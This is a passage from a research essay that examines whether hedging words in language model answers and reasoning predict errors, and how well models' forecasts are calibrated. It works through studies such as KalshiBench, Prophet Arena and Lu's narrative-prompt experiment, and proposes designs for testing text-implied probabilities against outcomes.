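Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) found evidence in the other direction in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*. They had nine models reason about 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is", and recorded the probability of the option each model chose. They then used regression to relate this confidence to phrases in the reasoning. In a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence in the final answer, while "double check" and "make mistake" were associated with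 lower confidence. Many of the phrases that predicted confidence had no weight in a second regression that predicted accuracy.

A model may write "perhaps" in the middle of its reasoning to introduce the next idea to try, and by the end it may have settled on one. To test whether such phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told nine models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to it. Calibration error fell for seven models, but accuracy for the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 62% to 25%. Telling the models to use the phrases also reduced calibration error for five of them, so the test is weak evidence that these particular words are responsible.

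### Why a real difference can be a weak signal

Sadi and colleagues found a clear link between hedging and error, but a reader could not have used it to identify the wrong answers. The study's percentages imply roughly these counts.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40% |

Discarding every hedged answer would remove a quarter of the wrong answers and 72 right ones, lowering the error rate from 44% to 40%. The 390 unhedged errors are the larger problem, because people tend to rely on a plain statement almost as readily as on a confident one.

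For a signal that is either present or absent, AUROC depends only on the gap between the two hedging rates:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) ÷ 2

Here this gives 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2, or 0.57, close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues obtained with three classes. A model that hedged 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would reach 0.75. Collecting more answers would make the existing gap more certain without widening it, so a tiny p-value for the difference is no reason to treat a hedge as a reliable sign that a single answer is wrong.

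Measures that ignore wording can have the same weakness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured how much a model's sampled answers disagreed on questions about common misconceptions. Disagreement averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.58, because the model had learned many of the misconceptions and repeated them consistently.

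How much a reader can learn from a hedge also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a much better model hedges at the rates Sadi and colleagues found but gets only 5% of its answers wrong. Only about one in ten of its hedged answers would be wrong, because nearly all of its answers are right.

A weak signal can still be useful for comparing large groups of answers. At those same rates, a model would hedge 14% of its answers on a topic where it is wrong 20% of the time, and 19% where it is wrong 60% of the time. A researcher could detect that difference with 1,000 answers on each topic. Comparing two models this way would be unreliable, because models can differ in how often they hedge wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super only 18%, so a difference in hedging style could easily hide a difference in accuracy or create the appearance of one.

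### Requested and spontaneous hedges

The studies used different kinds of hedge, which may partly explain why their results differ. When a prompt asks for hedges, as Liu and Cohan's did, the model may add one to follow the instruction, whatever its confidence. The choice of phrase can still be informative, but Liu and Cohan found the models weakest at choosing it. VOCAL's fitted phrase values also come from answers to prompts that ask for hedges.

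Training affects when a model hedges without being prompted to. Several experiments have found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, so a model may learn to leave out informative hedges. Training may affect the wording of the reasoning less, which could be one reason why hedges there predict errors better than hedges in answers. The AUROCs of 0.75 for reasoning and 0.56 for answers aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and questions, and a count of hedges can rank answers more finely than three classes can.

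Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by giving the same models the same questions with and without a request for hedges, as suggested earlier for forecasts. They would score the hedges in the answer and in any visible reasoning separately, and check whether the hedges added by the request appear mostly in wrong answers.

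## Whether hedged forecasts are miscalibrated forecasts

A heavily hedged forecast may be exactly right, because the answer to a forecasting question is a probability. Factual questions have known answers, but even a forecaster who had read everything would have some doubt about next year's inflation. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that a perfect system would solve every mathematics problem with a confidence of 1.0, while markets and the weather contain randomness that no forecaster can remove.

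### When doubt is the right answer

Take a class of events that happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who gives each of them 50% is underconfident and has an average Brier score of 0.25. One who gives each of them 80% is calibrated and scores 0.16. If the events happen with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, then

average Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 here, and it is the same for any forecaster who gives all these events the same probability. The second term measures miscalibration, and for the underconfident forecaster it is (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09. For events that happen half the time, the second term is 0 if the forecast is 50% and 0.09 if it is 80%.

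Hedge density can't show whether a text's forecaster is underconfident or calibrated. An underconfident forecaster might write "The bill may pass" and a calibrated one "The bill will probably pass", and each sentence contains one hedge. Someone who writes "The bill has a 50% chance of passing" may use no words from the hedge list.

Recent forecasts by Claude models show that caution and fair calibration can go together. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no news and no prices. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 or so from always stating the base rate. For Claude Opus, the study splits the score into three parts:

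Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Opus's values were 0.012, 0.034 and 0.215, and reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives a Brier score of 0.193. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so the typical gap between probability and frequency was around 11 percentage points. Most of Opus's error arose because its forecasts did not separate likely events from unlikely ones well, and bolder wording would not have fixed that.

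### Skilled forecasters hedge more, but not in their best forecasts

At first sight, evidence from people also links hedging with accuracy. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a public site where users give probabilities for events and can add their reasons. Their data covered 441 yes-or-no questions, all closed by April 2019, and they kept 55,099 forecasts with written reasons, by 2,284 people. Users choose which questions to answer and could look skilled by choosing easy ones, so they standardised the Brier scores within each question before ranking the users.

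They then compared the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst. A neural network trained on data from the CoNLL-2010 competition marked a larger share of the best forecasters' sentences as uncertain, and the best forecasters also used more words from LIWC's "tentative" category. Their comments were longer (69 tokens on average, compared with 47) and contained less emotion, both positive and negative. They also quoted outside sources more often and used more numbers and more words about the past. In a classifier, "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely" were among the strongest signs of a good forecaster, while "it will be" and "will continue to" were signs of a bad one.

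These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the main results report their direction and do not report their size. The best forecasters wrote slightly longer sentences, which may explain some of the gap in uncertain sentences but would not affect the LIWC measure, because that is a share of words. The hedged comments also accompanied numerical forecasts. A user who gives an event 5% and comments that it "seems unlikely" has hedged the sentence but made a firm forecast, so tentative comments need not go with probabilities near 50%.

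Zong and colleagues also tried to identify good forecasters from their comments. Classifiers that used all the words told the two groups apart about 70% of the time, and one that used only the measures of uncertainty, quotation and time did so 65.5% of the time. In a separate test, they ranked new forecasters by their first comment alone. Of the top 100 in one language model's ranking, 67 belonged to the better half of all forecasters. When forecasters were ranked instead by the score of their first forecast, which is available only after the outcome is known, the number was 62.

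The pattern reversed for individual forecasts. Zong and colleagues collected 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share between 2014 and 2018. They measured each error relative to the actual earnings, standardised the errors within each analyst, and compared the 4,000 most accurate notes with the 4,000 least accurate. The accurate notes contained a smaller share of uncertain statements. The inaccurate notes contained more negative financial words, but the researchers counted positive and negative words separately, so they didn't repeat the earlier test of how emotional the language was.

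Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled people hedge more overall, but that each person is right more often when certain. An invented example shows how both can be true. In the example, a forecast counts as wrong if the outcome the forecaster thought more likely did not happen.

| Forecaster | Hedged forecasts that were wrong | Unhedged forecasts that were wrong | All wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
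| Careful | 12 of 60 (20%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 14 of 100 |
| Careless | 9 of 20 (45%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 33 of 100 |
| Both together | 21 of 80 (26%) | 26 of 120 (22%) | 47 of 200 |

Each forecaster is wrong more often when hedging, but the one who hedges more is wrong less often overall. Pooling their forecasts almost hides both patterns. Zong and colleagues looked for the second pattern among the analysts and found a correlation of −0.24 between an analyst's average error and share of uncertain statements. The correlation is negative, as they expected, but with only 19 analysts it could easily be due to chance.

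Differences between companies could also explain the reversal. Dividing the forecast error by actual earnings makes it enormous when a company earns almost nothing. In one case, an analyst predicted earnings of $1.63 per share and the company lost one cent, an error 164 times the size of the actual figure. If analysts hedge more about companies with unstable earnings, they are hedging about companies that are harder to forecast, and their doubt is justified.

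Later research on forecasters' written reasons looks at more than hedging. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, examined features such as the use of comparison classes (groups of similar past cases). *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) found that comments help combine a crowd's forecasts into one answer, even without information about the commenters.

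*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) relates reasoning patterns and older word-list features to accuracy, with separate analyses for single forecasts and for whole forecasters. The reversal in the earnings data suggests that this separation is needed. The paper covers 1,770 forecasters who had each explained their forecasts on at least ten questions. Their average accuracy was 0.13 on a standardised scale, where zero is the average for everyone who answered the same questions. People who regularly explain their forecasts are therefore slightly more accurate than average, and a collection of written forecasts may under-represent poor forecasters.

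### How the wording of a request changes the probabilities

Experiments with language models have found errors in both directions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The models received summaries of relevant news and made five predictions for each question. When asked directly for a probability, most were overconfident, especially about events to which they assigned high probabilities. GPT-4.1's forecasts were close to the observed frequencies up to about 70%, but their accuracy dropped sharply above that.

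Lu also used a narrative prompt with the same news. The model had to write a script, set on the day the question was resolved, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Lu specified in the prompt that the two are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which they regretted a mistaken forecast. Under this prompt, both Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. By the formula above, that adds 0.09 to the Brier score for those events.

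The table shows Brier scores for six of the models on the main set of 334 questions, using the median of the five predictions.

| Model | Direct prompt | Narrative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 |

Most models did worse when they wrote a script, although Qwen3-235B did not. The question and the news were the same under both prompts, so a probability taken from a script is poor evidence of what the model would forecast when asked directly. These models are old, and current ones may not react to the narrative prompt in the same way.

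### Caution on one benchmark and overconfidence on another

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives models news and current prices from the prediction market Kalshi. It covered 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Calibration was good, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.042 for GPT-5, compared with 0.069 for the market prices.

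In a sample of 100 events, Yang and colleagues found that most models gave less extreme probabilities than the market, which they call conservatism. Llama 4 Scout seldom gave a probability near certainty, even when the market price was close to it. But their comparison covers only markets that resolved "yes", where every forecast below 100% looks too cautious. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 80% to 100 events. If a researcher looks only at the 80 that happened, the forecaster seems underconfident by 20 points. The comparison shows that the models were more cautious than the market on those events, but not that they were too cautious. The market had the larger calibration error over the full benchmark, so some of the models' caution may have been an improvement.

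*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) presents KalshiBench, which uses questions from the same market but gives the models only the question and its rules. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025 and reports that all five were overconfident. The reported ECE was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, though the larger figure is probably wrong.

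Each model was instructed to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it almost certainly reported confidence in its own answer. A "no" with 95% confidence was therefore counted as a 95% probability of "yes". Three other models also seem to have reported confidence in their own answers part of the time.

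A safer comparison is between average confidence in either direction and accuracy, because a 5% and a 95% both count as 95% confidence.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
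| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident, but by much less than the published calibration errors suggest. Chance could explain Claude Opus 4.5's gap, since the standard error of the model's accuracy is about 2.7 points. Nel also concludes, mainly from GPT-5.2-XHigh's result, that extended reasoning harms calibration. But on the safer comparison, that model's gap is slightly smaller than Qwen's.

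### Results from 2026

Dai and colleagues tested several models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The models' stated probabilities were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.164 for the small model Qwen3-8B. Platt scaling, a correction with two parameters fitted to earlier outcomes, reduced Claude's ECE to 0.034. The forecasting system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) also applies statistical corrections to counter the models' biases.

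Dai and colleagues then asked the models how confident they were in their own forecasts. Higher confidence did not generally go with a lower Brier score. A closing sentence such as "I am fairly confident in this estimate" may therefore be of little use to a reader, even when the estimate itself is informative.

Models can differ in calibration even when they agree about what will happen. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker over 104 football matches. The models made similar predictions and could not beat the market, but their calibration differed sharply.

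The best systems have become more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that models are now roughly level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison depends on extrapolation, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It also covers only overall accuracy, which does not show how well calibrated the models are.

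### Why the studies point in different directions

The findings disagree partly because they rest on different comparisons. Prophet Arena found models cautious relative to market prices on events that happened, while the studies that found overconfidence compared forecasts with outcomes, for both events that happened and events that didn't. A model can be more cautious than an overconfident market and still be calibrated, or even overconfident.

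The information in the prompt probably matters too. A model given a market price of 80 cents can forecast close to 80%, and much of its calibration then comes from the market. KalshiBench gave models no market price. The mix of questions also differed, with sport accounting for 76% of events in Prophet Arena and 28% of questions in KalshiBench.

The prompt can push the same model in a different direction, as Lu's scripts did. The range of probabilities can also change how well calibrated a model looks. Lu found the models decently calibrated for events they considered very unlikely and overconfident about likely ones, so a model will look worse on a set of questions with many events it considers very likely than on a set it considers very unlikely.

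For these reasons, it is risky to call a model "underconfident" without naming the test conditions. Someone who finds many hedges in a model's essays cannot use the model's KalshiBench result to judge whether the hedging is excessive. That judgment requires a calibration test with the same kind of prompt, information and topic as the essays.

### The written reasons may not explain the number

If a forecast's wording reflects the evidence behind it, then removing important evidence should change the wording. In July 2026, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The model received a question with several news articles, wrote out its reasoning, and gave an answer with a probability. The researchers removed one article at a time and ran each version of the prompt three times.

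The researchers compared the model's reasoning before and after each removal by word overlap and similarity of character sequences. The reasoning varies from run to run even with identical articles, so they counted only changes larger than this normal variation. Across 1,303 removals, the change in probability and the change in reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.22. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning did not change beyond the normal variation.

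A reader of those 107 explanations would have had little chance of noticing that an influential article was missing. But an average of three runs is noisy, so some shifts of more than five points may be chance, and in those cases there would be no reason to expect the reasoning to change. The similarity measure is also crude, since replacing "likely" with "unlikely" in a long explanation would hardly affect it but would lower the text-implied probability by more than 40 points. Finding out whether the hedges followed the forecast would require raters to estimate the probability that each version implies.

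The results were more reassuring when the researchers inserted one misleading article into each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it for 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it for only 2.5%. An explanation can therefore reveal a source that misled the model, even though it is an incomplete record of what influenced the forecast.

Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning first. Its stated confidence correlated closely with its confidence after full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test questions. The immediate answer also matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the questions. For this model, much of the written reasoning seems to come after the confidence is set, so the doubts it expresses may have little effect on the probability it states.

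The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether its answer is right. The smaller model was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%. For example, answers it rated at 93% were right 70% of the time. A probe lowered ECE from 0.093 to 0.044, but ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than the stated numbers did (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). The researchers fitted the probe to past outcomes but left the stated numbers uncorrected, so a simple correction like Platt scaling might have reduced ECE by much of the same amount. For the study's two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probes also ranked answers better than the stated numbers did on the full test sets.

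Models differ in how closely their explanations match their probabilities. In Prophet Arena, a model judge rated from 1 to 5 how well each probability followed from the reasons given for it. GPT-5 averaged 3.97, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.39 and Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.37. On a sample of 170 predictions, human ratings differed from the judge's by less than half a point on average. Inferring a probability from a model's explanation is therefore safer for some models than for others, and a study has to measure how well the two match for each model.

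### A test with resolved forecasts

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* is a precedent for such a study, with human forecasters. It examined 3,622 forecasts from reports by intelligence analysts. Of these, 2,013 used verbal probabilities such as "likely", which the researchers turned into numbers and compared with outcomes. The forecasts showed very good calibration and discrimination, but were underconfident. The size of the underconfidence depends on the conversion, because a higher number for "likely" would have reduced it.

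A study of models can follow the same plan and add the model's own probability for each event. The researcher asks the model for forecasts in ordinary prose on questions that will resolve within months, without requesting probabilities. In a separate conversation, the same model gives a probability for each event. Human readers then estimate the probability that each prose claim implies, without knowing the model's figure or the outcome.

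For a group of similar claims, the error in the wording has two parts:

text − outcomes = (text − stated number) + (stated number − outcomes)

Suppose the wording of a model's forecasts implies an average probability of 50%, its stated probabilities average 70%, and 80% of the events happen. The wording is 30 points too low. The gap between the wording and the stated probabilities accounts for 20 of those points, and the error in the stated probabilities accounts for the other 10. The most common combinations of these two errors have different remedies.

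| Text implies | Model states | Events happen | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Nothing, because the doubt is justified |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | The wording is too cautious |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | The forecast is underconfident |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | The wording is too confident |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | The forecast is overconfident |

Next, the researcher checks whether hedge density predicts error. A plain correlation would mislead, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has higher Brier scores on uncertain events. The average Brier score is 0.25 for events such a forecaster puts at 50% and 0.09 for events it puts at 90%. If the forecaster hedges the first group and not the second, hedging will predict error even though the forecasts are calibrated.

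To hold difficulty fixed, the researcher needs another forecast m of the same event from the same day, such as a market price that the model did not see. Then

excess error = (p − o)² − (m − o)²

where p is the text-implied probability and o is the outcome. An invented example shows the difference this makes.

| Claims | Brier score of the text | Brier score of the market | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
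| Few hedges | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Many hedges | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The heavily hedged claims have more than twice the error, but market forecasts did just as badly on those events, so the hedges correctly mark events that were harder to predict. If the market had scored 0.13 on them, the excess error would have been 0.09, and the hedged claims would have been worse forecasts than necessary.

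With enough claims, a regression can use the exact hedge density:

excess error = a + b × hedge density + effects of topic, length and time to resolution

A positive b means that more heavily hedged forecasts fall further behind the market. The researcher should estimate b within each model and compare the models' averages separately, because the relationship within models can have the opposite sign from the relationship between them, as may have happened among the earnings analysts. Rerunning the regression with the model's stated number in place of p shows whether the problem lies in the wording or in the forecast. The regression should also include time to resolution, because forecasts generally improve as an event approaches. Yang and colleagues excluded predictions from the last three hours for this reason.

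The regression doesn't show whether the hedged forecasts are too cautious or too bold. To find out, the researcher rephrases each question so that "yes" is the outcome the market prices as more likely. If the market gives a bill a 20% chance of passing, the question becomes whether it will fail. If hedged claims imply 55% on average for outcomes that happen 80% of the time, they are 25 points too low. Questions on which the model's forecast favoured the other outcome need a separate line in the results, because a low probability there may reflect a mistaken belief instead of excessive caution.

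Detecting a 10-point difference between hedged and unhedged claims would take roughly 260 independent questions in each group, if the errors vary as much as GPT-4o's on Metaculus.

Hedges may add little information once the model's stated probability is known. Dai and colleagues trained a small model to correct larger models' forecasts using the question and the stated probability, and tested whether adding the written rationale helped. Adding it improved the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts but worsened it from 0.136 to 0.137 for Llama-3.3-70B's. The correcting model had only a billion parameters and may have missed subtle wording, but the prose seems unlikely to contain a strong independent signal.

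### Forecasts about AI that have not resolved

Nobody can yet calculate a Brier score for "AI systems could automate much of software engineering by 2030", but researchers can compare the wording with the model's stated probability, since that needs no outcome. They can also test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, the probability of automation by 2035 can't be lower than the probability by 2030. Yang and colleagues found that most models already handle nested and mutually exclusive outcomes correctly, so passing such a test is only weak evidence of accuracy.

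A long-range forecast has implications for the near future that can be scored sooner. If a model forecasts that software engineering will be automated by 2030, a researcher can ask it in 2026 how much code AI will write at a named company by the end of 2027. Researchers should choose these milestones carefully, because AI may meet all of them while the larger prediction fails. They should also archive the long-range forecasts with dates, thresholds and sources, so that others can score them later.

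A current model knows much of what happened after 2015, which complicates the seemingly quicker option of asking it to forecast from the standpoint of that year. Li, Li and Cong cite research in which models told to ignore such knowledge did not behave as if they lacked it.

The remaining option is to measure calibration on short-range questions and assume that it carries over to long-range ones. In Lu's study, an average of 38 days separated the forecast from the outcome. Applying such results to forecasts for 2035 assumes that the model's errors have the same direction and size over ten years as over five weeks, that it uses words like "likely" the same way over both periods, and that questions that resolve quickly resemble those that resolve slowly. There are reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

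A correction fitted to one set of short-range questions can fail even on another short-range set. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to data from Metaculus and Polymarket and applied it to Kalshi. This worsened the calibration of Qwen3-32B, raising its ECE from 0.097 to 0.148. The damage could be greater over longer periods. Suppose events that a model puts at 65% happen 80% of the time at short range, and a researcher raises all such forecasts to 80%. If only 55% of the long-range events happen, the correction increases the error on them from 10 points to 25.

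Long-range records of human forecasts exist, but they cover different subjects. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years that people had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation, but not on every topic. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. AI capabilities have changed quickly, so even a good record on slow-changing topics would only weakly support a forecast about AI capabilities.

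A researcher can at least test how calibration changes with the forecast horizon by having the same model forecast similar AI milestones one month, six months and two years ahead. As the outcomes arrive, the researcher can compare the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies at each horizon. If the model is underconfident at one month but overconfident at two years, there is no basis for telling it to hedge less about 2035.
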